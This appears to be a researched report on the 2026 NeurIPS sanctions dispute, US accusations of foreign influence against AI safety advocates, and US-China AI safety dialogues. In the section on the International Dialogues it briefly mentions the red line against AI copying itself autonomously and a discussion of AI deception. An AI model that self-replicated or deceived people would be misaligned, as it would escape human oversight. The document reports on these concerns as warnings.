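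Reviewers were already withdrawing. Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, both of the Chinese technology company Tencent, declined senior roles at the conference, according to a summary attached to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Jiang Nan, at the University of Illinois, declined to review for the first time since 2020. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, also refused, although she had no connection with any listed institution or sanctioned country.

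On Friday 27 March CAST stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. In its *Statement* (2026), CAST also announced that researchers applying for its projects could no longer cite papers from that year's conference as representative achievements.

The organisers apologised the same day. On its website, NeurIPS (2026) admitted that its handbook had linked to a tool covering "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference had to follow. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its legal team and took responsibility for the error as an organisation. The organisers replaced the link and clarified the text. Given the time difference between Beijing and California, CAST had probably acted before it knew about the apology.

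### What American law required

The dispute was confusing because the United States keeps several lists of foreign organisations, and a company can be on one but not the others.

| List | What it restricts | Examples | Does it stop a conference from reviewing a paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN list (Treasury) | Almost all dealings with Americans, who must also freeze the listed party's property | Terrorist groups, criminal organisations | Perhaps not, but NeurIPS treats it as a bar |
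| List of Chinese military-industrial companies (Treasury) | Americans' trading in the companies' shares | Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii | No |
| Entity List (Commerce) | Supply of goods, software and technology covered by export rules | Huawei, Zhipu | No |

The Treasury's search tool covers both of its lists. Huawei is on the second, which bars American investors from buying certain shares but doesn't restrict peer review. An author at Huawei who searched for the company's name would have found a match and could easily have concluded that she was banned. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* confirms that the United States limits business with the organisations in the wider database but has no rules about their academic publishing or conference attendance.

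Journalists mixed up the lists too. Caixin put Huawei, SenseTime and several other companies on the narrower SDN list. If that were right, the correction would not have helped them. The accounts in The Wire China and *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* are more convincing, because they treat the SDN list as mainly a tool against terrorists and criminals. The list still matters for China, since Tang puts the number of Chinese entities on it at about 873.

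The law may not have required NeurIPS to refuse papers, even from organisations on the SDN list. In 1988 Congress barred presidents from using their emergency sanctions powers to block the exchange of publications and other information. Officials and publishers have since argued about how much help a publisher may give an author. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from countries under trade embargoes. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, this allowed the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to continue reviewing and copyediting work from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan.

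The Treasury distinguished between reviewing a paper and helping to write it. A reviewer is allowed to point out that a proof fails for negative numbers, but rewriting the proof or restructuring the paper might be a service that the sanctions forbid. Ordinary conference reviewing is clearly permitted.

But the 2004 decision concerned authors in embargoed countries, and dealing with a blocked organisation is riskier. A conference also takes registration fees and may give the organisation a stage or a booth. The foundation therefore had good reason to refuse money from anyone on the SDN list, but less reason to refuse to read their papers. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the handbook could have explained whether the organisers had asked the Treasury for an exemption.

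NeurIPS linked to the wrong tool, which extended its rule from blocked parties to companies that Americans can lawfully deal with in many ways. It also left "affiliated" undefined. A doctoral student in the United States told Caixin that he had faced informal restrictions when looking for work there because he had once interned at a Chinese institution that Washington later sanctioned. A cautious organiser could have read the clause as covering people like him. Another version of the handbook, numbered 2026.1, addresses the matter only by referring to guidelines from the State Department, which does not maintain either Treasury list. The foundation seems to have been confused about its obligations.

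#### The argument for a stricter rule

A conference has respectable reasons to go further than the law requires. American officials restricted Huawei and Megvii because of concerns about China's military and its surveillance of its own people, and a conference gives such companies prestige and recruits. ByteDance was one of the largest sponsors of NeurIPS in 2025, and Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou also had booths, where they hoped to attract Chinese graduates of American universities. Nikkei's reporters spoke to a Chinese student in Florida who works on sensors with military uses.

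A ban on papers would be a poor way to deal with recruitment. It would leave the unlisted companies' booths open and make it harder for Americans to learn what the listed companies had discovered. Organisers could instead refuse sponsorship from particular companies and still review their research. They would also have to consider the effect on Chinese scientists already in the United States. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks these scientists do a quarter to a third of American AI research, and he doubts that anything stolen could be worth as much as they contribute.

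### Why the organisers gave way so quickly

NeurIPS depends on Chinese researchers. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed the institutions behind every paper it accepted in 2025 for AI World, a project that maps AI research. According to The Wire China's account of their analysis, China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor. The exact Chinese share depends on how one counts joint papers and authors with two employers. A rough comparison comes from the Association for Computing Machinery, a New York publisher of computing research, where Chinese corresponding authors accounted for 40 percent of 40,000 articles in 2025, twice the 2020 figure.

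Losing reviewers could have caused trouble sooner than losing papers. Suppose a conference has 300 papers and 300 reviewers, and each paper needs four reviews, so each reviewer does four. If 100 Chinese researchers withdraw one paper each and stop reviewing, the conference shrinks, but the remaining 200 reviewers still do four reviews each. If the same 100 people stop reviewing while their students and co-authors continue to submit, the other 200 reviewers have to do six each. The CCF had asked for a complete boycott, but a partial one would have been harder to manage. Reviewers outside China, such as Tan and Jiang, could make the shortage worse by declining to review, even if no Chinese papers were withdrawn.

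The timing also favoured the Chinese associations. The NeurIPS deadline for full papers was 6 May, so authors had about six weeks to decide where to submit, and a long legal argument would have lasted past the deadline.

Individual scientists rarely have this much influence over a conference. If one researcher in Nanjing boycotts NeurIPS, she loses a publication and the organisers hardly notice. The CCF and CAST could reduce her disadvantage by making a NeurIPS paper worth less to all her colleagues too. The threat was credible because they controlled recognition and money.

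Still, the organisers' explanation that they had made a mistake is plausible. The written clause named only the SDN list, which is hard to explain if they had meant to ban everyone in the wider database. They also gave up little by correcting the mistake, since they only had to replace a link and some text, and no American official seems to have insisted on the broader version. Without the boycott, they might have taken months to notice the error, or left it alone because their lawyers preferred to be safe.

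The IEEE had made a similar mistake in 2019, when it stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing papers after the US added the company to its Entity List. It reversed the decision within weeks. *When politics invades the lab* (2026) also cites this precedent. NeurIPS and the IEEE both went further than American restrictions required. Their lawyers had reason to be cautious, since violating sanctions can bring heavy penalties, while excluding too many foreign authors usually brings only complaints.

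Some researchers wanted a more permanent solution and proposed moving the foundation out of American jurisdiction. The organisers had already chosen to hold the 2026 conference in Sydney, but American sanctions still applied to the Californian foundation that ran it. Moving the foundation might help, though its American staff and reviewers would still have to obey American law.

### CAST's penalties for Chinese scholars

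After the organisers apologised, CAST issued a second statement on 31 March explaining that its measures still applied. The Chinese associations could have declared victory instead, since the CCF had threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list only if the organisers failed to correct the rule.

The new statement was milder in tone. CAST described submitting and publishing papers as scholars' legitimate right and promised not to interfere or to attach any political or moral meaning to the decision, according to UDN's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議*. Researchers could also go to Sydney with money from elsewhere. The practical terms were these:

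- CAST would not pay for anyone to attend NeurIPS 2026.
- It would go on recognising papers from 2025 and earlier.
- An author with a 2026 paper could apply to the relevant national society to have it assessed, and CAST would follow that society's conclusion.
- It would decide later about papers from 2027 onwards.

This was a small concession at most. CAST had already allowed national societies to assess the 2026 papers in its first statement. In the second, it clarified the procedure and reassured authors that they were free to submit, but it did not restore funding or automatic recognition.

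CAST's penalties could also affect people the American rule had never threatened, such as a young mathematician at a university on no American list. Even under its broadest reading, the NeurIPS clause applied only to listed organisations and their affiliates. CAST's measures also continued after NeurIPS had corrected the clause. A doctoral student who needed CAST's money would have found it much harder to go than a professor with a large grant, who could pay for her own flight and wait for an assessment.

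Many scholars feared more than the written penalties. A Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair, overseeing reviewers, told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a paper would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in different places under different constraints. CAST's later promise not to attach political meaning to submissions evidently did not convince everyone.

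Chinese officials had a reasonable argument for reducing the country's dependence on foreign conferences. An American foundation's mistake had briefly put Chinese careers at risk, and a future American government could make a similar rule on purpose. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the organising committee of NeurIPS 2026, wrote that researchers "cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." A commentator on the website of People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, hoped the dispute would speed up the development of China's own conferences and journals. But CAST could have supported them without making it harder for Chinese scientists to attend NeurIPS.

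### Chinese participation in NeurIPS 2026

It is too early to tell how many Chinese researchers stayed away. The organisers do not seem to have published the number of papers submitted in 2026 or a breakdown by country, and attendance cannot be counted until the conference, which runs from 6 to 13 December in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris.

The available evidence suggests the boycott did not greatly damage the conference. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than the previous year, and accepted 102. These figures are weak evidence about Chinese participation, because the organisers do not report where the proposals came from. But Yisen Wang of Peking University is a tutorial chair, and Liu Tieyan is the first invited speaker from a mainland Chinese university or research institute, according to NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026). He is one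 of only 13 invited speakers that NeurIPS (2026) lists across the three cities. The organisers evidently still wanted prominent Chinese scientists, and at least some of those scientists were willing to come.

The CCF had also lowered its ranking of another large meeting, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, but Chinese researchers still submitted more papers to its 2026 conference than researchers from any other country. Many then could not attend because of visas, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Recognition at home may therefore matter less to Chinese authors than the associations hoped, at least when the penalty is only a lower ranking. CAST's measures were harsher and more openly political, so they could affect NeurIPS more.

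The dispute may do more harm if it makes Chinese researchers prefer conferences that Americans rarely attend. In the weeks after the apology, CAST and other national bodies asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make them more competitive. Americans could submit papers to these conferences too. But Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University and a former communications chair of NeurIPS, says colleagues already worry about giving talks at Chinese universities, partly because of earlier American investigations of scientists with Chinese ties.

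## Accusations of foreign influence against safety advocates

People whom politicians accuse of working for a foreign power can rarely prove that nobody directs them. They cannot settle most of the dispute by correcting a text, as the NeurIPS organisers could. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked whether a British research organisation was an unregistered foreign agent. In 2026 other Republicans cited a public discussion with two Chinese scientists as evidence of a campaign against American AI. Nobody in either episode seems to have lost funding or faced charges, but the accusation widened, and Donald Trump eventually directed it at people who say AI could destroy the world.

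### Cruz's letter about a British organisation

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a British non-profit that studies how governments and companies can manage AI's risks. In November 2024, GovAI and UK AISI were about to host an invitation-only conference in San Francisco on the frameworks that developers had promised at Seoul. It was due to begin on the day the Network's first meeting ended in the same city.

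Cruz was then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee and would soon be its chairman. On 21 November he wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland that GovAI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

The act allows people to speak for a foreign body, but it requires the agents of a "foreign principal" to register with the Justice Department and disclose their relationship, activities and payments. A foreign principal can be a government, a private organisation or a person abroad. An agent is someone who acts at the principal's order or request, or under its direction or control, and engages in political activities in its interest. These activities include almost any attempt to influence American officials or the public on policy, so a comment on a draft technical standard could count. Wilfully failing to register is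 punishable by up to five years in prison.

Cruz shortened the definition of a foreign agent in a way that made foreign funding look sufficient by itself. In the full statute, the words about funding describe an intermediary that gives the agent orders. A lobbyist who takes orders from an American company, for example, can be a foreign agent if a foreign body finances that company. But a researcher who decides for herself what to write does not become an agent merely by accepting a foreign grant.

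Cruz had good evidence that GovAI was politically active. GovAI had commented on proposed federal policies and spoken at a Senate forum on AI, and its staff had met policymakers in Washington. It also belonged to the American AI Safety Institute's consortium, and NIST had cited it several times in draft guidance on the misuse of AI models. GovAI had published much of this itself, and Cruz took several examples from its annual report.

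Cruz had less evidence that anyone abroad directed this work. GovAI had "research collaborations" with UK AISI, but he did not cite any instruction or payment from the British government. He may not have needed to, because GovAI had an American branch, which he called a shell with a "virtual office", and the branch's leaders lived in Britain. *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes his theory that foreign interests control the branch. On this reading, the British organisation is the principal and its American office is the agent. Cruz's description of GovAI as a "principal of a foreign agent" is confusing, since the law requires the agent to register.

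The act exempts academic and scientific work, but only for people who do nothing else. Cruz cited a 2023 Justice Department opinion that any political activity would forfeit the exemption. This is a problem for safety researchers, who often test a model or study a risk and then advise officials on how to respond. The act also exempts agents of private foreign bodies who register as ordinary lobbyists. Cruz did not discuss this exemption, and it is unclear whether GovAI could have used it.

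#### An ally as the foreign influence

Cruz argued that European governments had spent years regulating American technology in Europe and were now trying to do so inside the United States. He thought that talk of AI risks would lead to censorship, and that regulation would put the country behind China. He added that Congress had not authorised the Biden administration's AI agreements with Britain and other European governments, and that Americans had a right to know which foreigners were trying to shape their laws.

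The demand for disclosure is reasonable, and it would apply equally to a foreign group that wanted less regulation. But Cruz cited the European Union's AI Act as an example of the extreme approach he attributed to "European governments", although Britain had left the Union and had no comparable law. He also described the supposed risks as disinformation, bias and environmental damage, omitting the dangerous capabilities that UK AISI tests for. Three months later, Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris declaration.

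GovAI told FedScoop (*Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*) that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required. The Justice Department did not immediately comment. Cruz had asked for the department's correspondence with GovAI by 12 December, but no reply, charge or order to register seems to have become public. In February 2025 Pam Bondi, the new attorney general, limited criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which made a prosecution of GovAI even less likely. GovAI continued to publish research.

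Lawyers at Wiley expected more scrutiny of foreign-linked groups that try to influence American AI policy. This scrutiny burdens groups even when nobody is charged. A small organisation invited to a Senate forum may have to pay a lawyer before it can accept. A group registered as a foreign agent must say so on its materials, and an official might prefer to invite somebody else.

### The Sanders panel

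On 29 April 2026 Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, held a discussion in the Capitol about the danger of losing control of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that it lasted about 75 minutes and that anyone could watch it live. The participants included Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined by video from China.

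Xue is a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University and chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. Yi Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a member of Xue's committee. China also nominated him to the International AI Safety Report's panel. Sanders announced the committee posts when he introduced the two men, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He did not mention that Xue is also a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet.

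The two speakers from North American universities were the most pessimistic. Krueger put the chance of catastrophe above 50 percent if nobody acts, and Tegmark thought it was probably well above 20 percent. Both objected to companies' attempts to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every task. Zeng agreed that nobody yet knows how to keep such a system safe. But he "respectfully" disagreed with Krueger about the future, because he thought people could eventually build one that cares about weaker species.

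Xue focused more on institutions. He called international efforts to manage AI risks fragmented and not very effective, partly because of tension between the major powers. He wanted to replace the "inaccurate narrative" of a race between the United States and China with the idea of a global race to build safe and reliable models. He proposed that the two countries find "safe zones" where they could jointly develop safety standards, technology and protocols. When asked about China's own rules, he described a multilayered system that still had weaknesses.

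#### The critics and Sanders's reply

Before the event, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. In his view, the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except America set the global standard. In the same post, quoted by Domino Theory, he compared the panel to asking Hugo Chávez, the late Venezuelan president, for economic advice.

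Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, objected to offering China "a seat at the table" while it was shutting American companies out, noting that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus. He called the offer absurd. Michael Sobolik of the conservative Hudson Institute told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but thought Americans should not discuss them in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party. The Washington Post's editorial board called the senator's hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy.

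Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could sit down too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). This is a good answer to the charge that talking to Chinese officials is disloyal in itself. It is less effective against Harrigan, because a president can demand something in return and a panel cannot. But the panel also had nothing to give away, since it had no power over American rules and the Chinese speakers received no model, code or unpublished research.

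A better objection to the event is that China could gain from a warning even if the warning is correct. Suppose Krueger is right and the United States slows down, but China does not. The danger remains and China catches up. Americans who accept the scientists' argument therefore have reason to ask what China would do in return. The panellists had a partial answer, since they wanted cooperation between the two governments and not only American restraint. But in March Sanders had introduced a bill that would halt the building of American data centres whatever China did.

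Some safety advocates distanced themselves from Beijing. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and tries to interest conservatives in AI safety, told Axios (*Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, 2026) that China's ruling party is "our adversary" and that Washington must negotiate from strength. Tegmark joked on the panel about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", referring to Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who also fears advanced AI. It is less plausible to accuse people like Bannon and Steinhauser of serving China, but they may protect themselves by avoiding the joint appearances that Sanders organised.

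### From a panel to an alleged campaign

On 18 May the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a Washington group that promotes Bitcoin and American computing infrastructure, published *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). Its author, Sam Lyman, had been Bessent's chief speechwriter. Before that he had worked for Riot Platforms, a digital asset and AI infrastructure company.

Lyman opens with the Sanders panel and calls it "the culmination of an influence campaign". He attributes the campaign to Chinese and Russian state media, a group of American non-profits funded by the businessman Neville Roy Singham, and European billionaires who give to American advocacy groups. Most of his evidence concerns opposition to data centres. He does not name Tegmark or Krueger or connect either to foreign money.

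The most serious part of the case concerns Singham, an American who lives in Shanghai. Lyman cites estimates that he gave $278 million to six American non-profits between 2017 and 2023. The New York Times found that groups in his network closely follow Chinese government positions and interview each other's representatives without disclosing their ties. One of the groups, CodePink, campaigns against data centres. American officials have good reason to ask where the money comes from.

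Lyman's answer to that question is weaker. In a case against an Indian news site, Delhi police called the Chinese government the network's "ultimate paymaster". By the end of his report, Lyman describes this accusation as "judicially identified", although he cites only the police document and no judge's finding.

The billionaires are Swiss and British, so this part of the report is closer to Cruz's letter than to anything China did. Lyman puts their gifts to American groups at more than $2 billion and claims a significant portion now goes to organisations leading the opposition to data centres. The only total he gives for such organisations is $39 million, about 2 percent of the larger sum, and it comes from a different study. One of his clearest examples is a $1.3 million grant to the educational arm of one of the more than 230 signatories of a letter demanding a moratorium.

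Lyman has stronger evidence that Xue and Zeng have often appeared in Chinese state media. Zeng wrote an article for China Daily in 2022 that used one of Xi's foreign policy slogans, and Xue told the broadcaster CGTN in February 2025 that American chip controls were counterproductive. Lyman then claims that Xue delivered "the same position" in the Capitol. But *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reproduces Xue's answers to Sanders, and none of them mentions chips, export controls or data centres. Lyman also dates the CGTN interview to less than three months before the panel, but the gap was 14 months.

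He leaves open whether his three sources coordinate, which removes most of the support for calling the panel a culmination. Two officials can share their government's view of AI governance without having helped organise protests about electricity bills in Virginia.

#### The letters from Congress

The suspicion predated the panel. In March, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had suggested that China would want to turn Americans against data centres. In early June he and two colleagues asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for information about foreign campaigns. The committee's *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries' Efforts* cites as background Lyman's report and another by Power the Future, an energy advocacy group that had noticed similar wording in campaigns in several states. TechRadar's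 *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* pointed out that 55 percent of the politicians who had publicly opposed data centre projects were Republicans.

Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, went further on 10 June. He asked the Justice Department for a full investigation and complained that nobody in the Singham network had been charged under the foreign agents law. According to Fox News' *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*, his argument also drew attention to the university of Xue, who had spoken at a public discussion, and American officials watch that university because of its part in China's military research.

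In July Representative Lance Gooden and five other Republicans asked the department to investigate foreign interference in AI policy generally. Gooden's office connected the letter to a bill he had introduced in 2025, which would make think tanks and non-profits disclose significant gifts from foreign governments and political parties. The bill seems a more useful response than investigating everyone who opposes data centres, because it would apply to groups on all sides and would not require anyone to decide which opinions help China.

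In September Jason Smith, chairman of the House tax committee, and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China urged the tax authorities to investigate tax-exempt groups, alleging that the Chinese Communist Party was exploiting such groups to turn Americans against data centres (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race*). The two congressmen had already asked for an examination of the Singham network in April, before the Sanders panel.

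In testimony to a House subcommittee on 15 September, Lyman was more careful than some of the politicians who had used his work. "Two things can be true at once," he said, according to IANS. He believed that a foreign campaign existed and that Americans had genuine concerns about data centres that deserved to be heard.

Trump had made no such distinction the day before. He wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that only China was happy about, and warned "Treasonists" and "Traitors" to beware. He also called people who say AI will destroy the world "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". That week the Justice Department reminded the public that people who advance a foreign power's goals at events such as demonstrations may have to register as foreign agents. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*, treats this as a threat to AI protesters.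 Given the timing, he may be right, but he acknowledges that the department named no particular protests.

### What OpenAI found

The best public evidence of a covert Chinese operation came from OpenAI on 10 June, the same day as Cotton's letter. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that the company had banned. One group produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. The other criticised American tariffs, and its operators told ChatGPT to show Trump but not Xi in the images. This second group was connected to a network of probably fake social media accounts, which also seem to have spread a false story that OpenAI had lost users' data.

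OpenAI could see the operators' requests, so it had better evidence than researchers who compare slogans. But it wants to build data centres, and outsiders cannot check its records. Still, it did not exaggerate the operation's success, reporting no evidence that the material had spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own activity.

In September, Lyman also told the subcommittee that the social media platform X had disclosed about 200,000 suspected fake Chinese accounts, of which about 200, or one in a thousand, had posted against American data centres. A few hundred accounts could still matter in a local dispute, but these figures are not evidence that data centres were a Chinese priority on X.

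OpenAI's summary supports the claim that Chinese operators tried to exploit American anger about electricity prices, but it does not show that they caused it. Samm Sacks, an American scholar of Chinese technology policy, thinks Chinese state media probably take up existing American complaints. The summary does not mention safety researchers, Sanders or his panel, and it is irrelevant to Krueger's reasons for worrying about superintelligence.

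Sanders links the two debates. His office said the data centre bill was meant to slow the development of AI, which many safety advocates also want. Critics can therefore argue that Chinese posts about electricity bills indirectly help the safety cause. But nobody could fairly blame the advocates for that help unless they had asked for it or at least known about it.

### How to judge such an accusation

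A reader can begin by looking for evidence of foreign direction or funding. Sharing opinions with a foreign campaign is poor evidence, because foreign operators copy opinions that are already popular. Suppose 1,000 people speak against data centres and Beijing directs 10 of them. All 10 complain about electricity prices, but so do 700 of the other 990. The chance that Beijing directs a speaker who complains about prices is then 10 in 710, or 1.4 percent, which is hardly more than the 1 percent for speakers in general.

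Payments are better evidence of foreign direction than slogans. In an invented example, Beijing directs 10 of 1,000 speakers. Eight of those 10 have taken money from a Chinese government body, and so have 2 of the other 990, for unrelated work. A speaker who has taken such money then has an 80 percent chance of being directed by Beijing. The example illustrates why investigators should spend their time on bank records and instructions instead of slogans.

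Disclosure also matters, because an audience can allow for a government adviser's interests if it knows that he is one. Finally, a reader can ask whether the argument would hold if somebody else made it. Zeng's claim that nobody knows how to control superintelligence does not depend on his honesty, because Krueger made it too. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged companies to slow the improvement of their models, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Xue's description of Chinese regulation depends much more on its source. He did not mention, for example, that Chinese rules also require AI models to censor criticism of the Communist Party.

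| Accused | Direction or money | Disclosure | The argument without its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | British leaders and an American branch, but no known order or payment from the British government | Published its policy work and its leaders' names | Others can assess its proposals on testing |
| Xue and Zeng | Both advise the Chinese government, but nobody has shown that it arranged the panel | Sanders gave their committee posts but not Xue's State Council post | The warning stands, but the account of Chinese rules needs checking |
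| Singham's groups | Large gifts from one donor in Shanghai; Chinese government money is alleged | The New York Times found undisclosed ties | Anyone can check claims about electricity prices |
| The banned ChatGPT accounts | OpenAI thinks they probably came from China | The operators hid who they were | Residents had already raised the same complaint |

The test can miss subtler influence. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, told the September hearing that Beijing usually cannot command an American university or activist. Instead, it cultivates people by offering access to officials, data and research partners, and it can refuse visas to those who displease it. A researcher who depends on such access might soften her criticism of China without being ordered or paid to. This is a good reason for her to disclose the relationship, and for colleagues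 who don't need a visa to check her conclusions.

The same questions apply to the accusers. Lyman's report disclosed his work for Bessent and Riot Platforms, so readers could take it into account. Domino Theory also mentions Build American AI, a non-profit that has links to executives at OpenAI and Palantir and pays influencers to praise AI and stoke fear of China. Many people who see the posts probably do not know who paid for them.

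### What happened to the people accused

No public report shows that GovAI, Sanders or any of the four panellists lost funding or faced legal action because of these accusations. The panel took place despite the criticism. When Lyman published his report in May, even the Singham groups, against whom there is much more evidence, still had their tax exemptions and had not been charged under the foreign agents law. In June the FBI would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to The Western Journal's *Congressmen Allege 'Foreign Influence Campaigns' Are Behind Data Center Revolt*. A confidential inquiry could exist, and the September request to the tax authorities was too recent to have had much effect by the end of that month.

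The political climate did not end discussion of cooperation either. Twelve days after the panel, Sanders cited it in his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, which welcomed news that Trump and Xi would discuss AI risks. An official dialogue followed in September. Bessent later expected the two countries to share good testing practices, so he evidently objected less to the subject than to who was discussing it.

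The advocates also kept working. On 15 September, the day of Lyman's testimony, Tegmark's institute held an assembly in Washington. The scheduled speakers included Sanders, Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly*. Sanders called for a treaty with China at the event. All the speakers Common Dreams names work in the United States, but its list is incomplete, so it is unclear whether the institute invited any Chinese scientists.

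## Safety research and expert meetings between Americans and Chinese

American and Chinese experts kept meeting throughout 2025 and 2026, mostly to talk and to agree on texts. Max Tegmark and Xue Lan, who had both spoken on the Sanders panel in April 2026, sat on the steering committee of a conference on AI safety research in Singapore the next month. It opened on 18 May, the day the Bitcoin Policy Institute published its report on the supposed Chinese campaign. The experts exchanged very little that a government would want to keep secret, which makes the meetings hard to attack but also limits what they can achieve.

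### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, has organised five International Dialogues on AI Safety since October 2023, first at Ditchley Park in England, then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Most of the participants are eminent scientists. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

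The participants usually finish by signing a statement. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself autonomously and helping to develop weapons. In Venice that September they called AI safety a global public good. According to the summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they wanted governments to encourage safety institutes, prepare for emergencies and support research into ways of checking developers' claims. They discussed deception by AI systems in Shanghai in July 2025.

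The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, refers to the first two statements in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Bucknall and colleagues mention the Venice meeting as a reason to think that rivals could work together on verification, but Bengio took part in both the meeting and their paper, so this is hardly independent use. No government appears to have made the red lines binding. The scientists probably have more influence when they advise their own governments, but that advice is very hard to trace to a particular meeting.

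### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government invited a larger and more varied group to a conference in April 2025. The organisers wanted to identify technical safety research that experts broadly agree is valuable and to encourage international work on it, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025). Yaqi Li, in a China Focus essay, counts 88 signatories from 11 countries. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written from the hosts' side, credits more than 100 experts, also from 11 countries, perhaps because some contributors did not sign.

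*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the second edition, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Casper and Mindermann wrote it with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The contributors included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on the American side, and of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei on the Chinese side. Others came from the AI testing bodies of Britain, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Two worked for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), part of the Chinese industry ministry. The list includes nobody from CAISI or any other American government body.

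The document is unusual in having contributors from both Anthropic, which refuses Chinese customers, and Alibaba, which American agencies later accused of copying American models. But the contributors took part as individuals and did not run experiments together. The lead writers drafted the document from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas, sent it to the steering committee and the participants, and revised it several times in response to comments.

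In 2025 the experts divided safety research into assessing risks, developing safer systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, society's ability to cope with failures and misuse. The participants also produced a companion report on AI agents, with ten principles such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs and keeping a record of what it does. Leading developers described their practices for this report, so they shared at least some practical knowledge.

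The most obvious use of the first consensus was in writing the second. Casper and Mindermann also sorted the 2026 priorities by policy area to help officials who fund research or write standards. It is much less clear whether any official has funded a project because of these priorities.

### Visits to Shanghai and Beijing in 2026

On 10 March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum held a smaller meeting with Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how their countries regulate frontier AI and discuss international coordination. The meeting seems to have produced no joint document. Li, who cites it as evidence that cooperation survived, has held research posts at the Fudan institute that published an account of the meeting.

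Three Americans arrived in Shanghai on 22 April and left Beijing six days later, the day before the Sanders panel. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) is their account of the trip. Steven Kelly is a retired FBI agent who twice served on the staff of the National Security Council. Mark Beall was the first director of AI strategy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Karson Elmgren studies China at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group.

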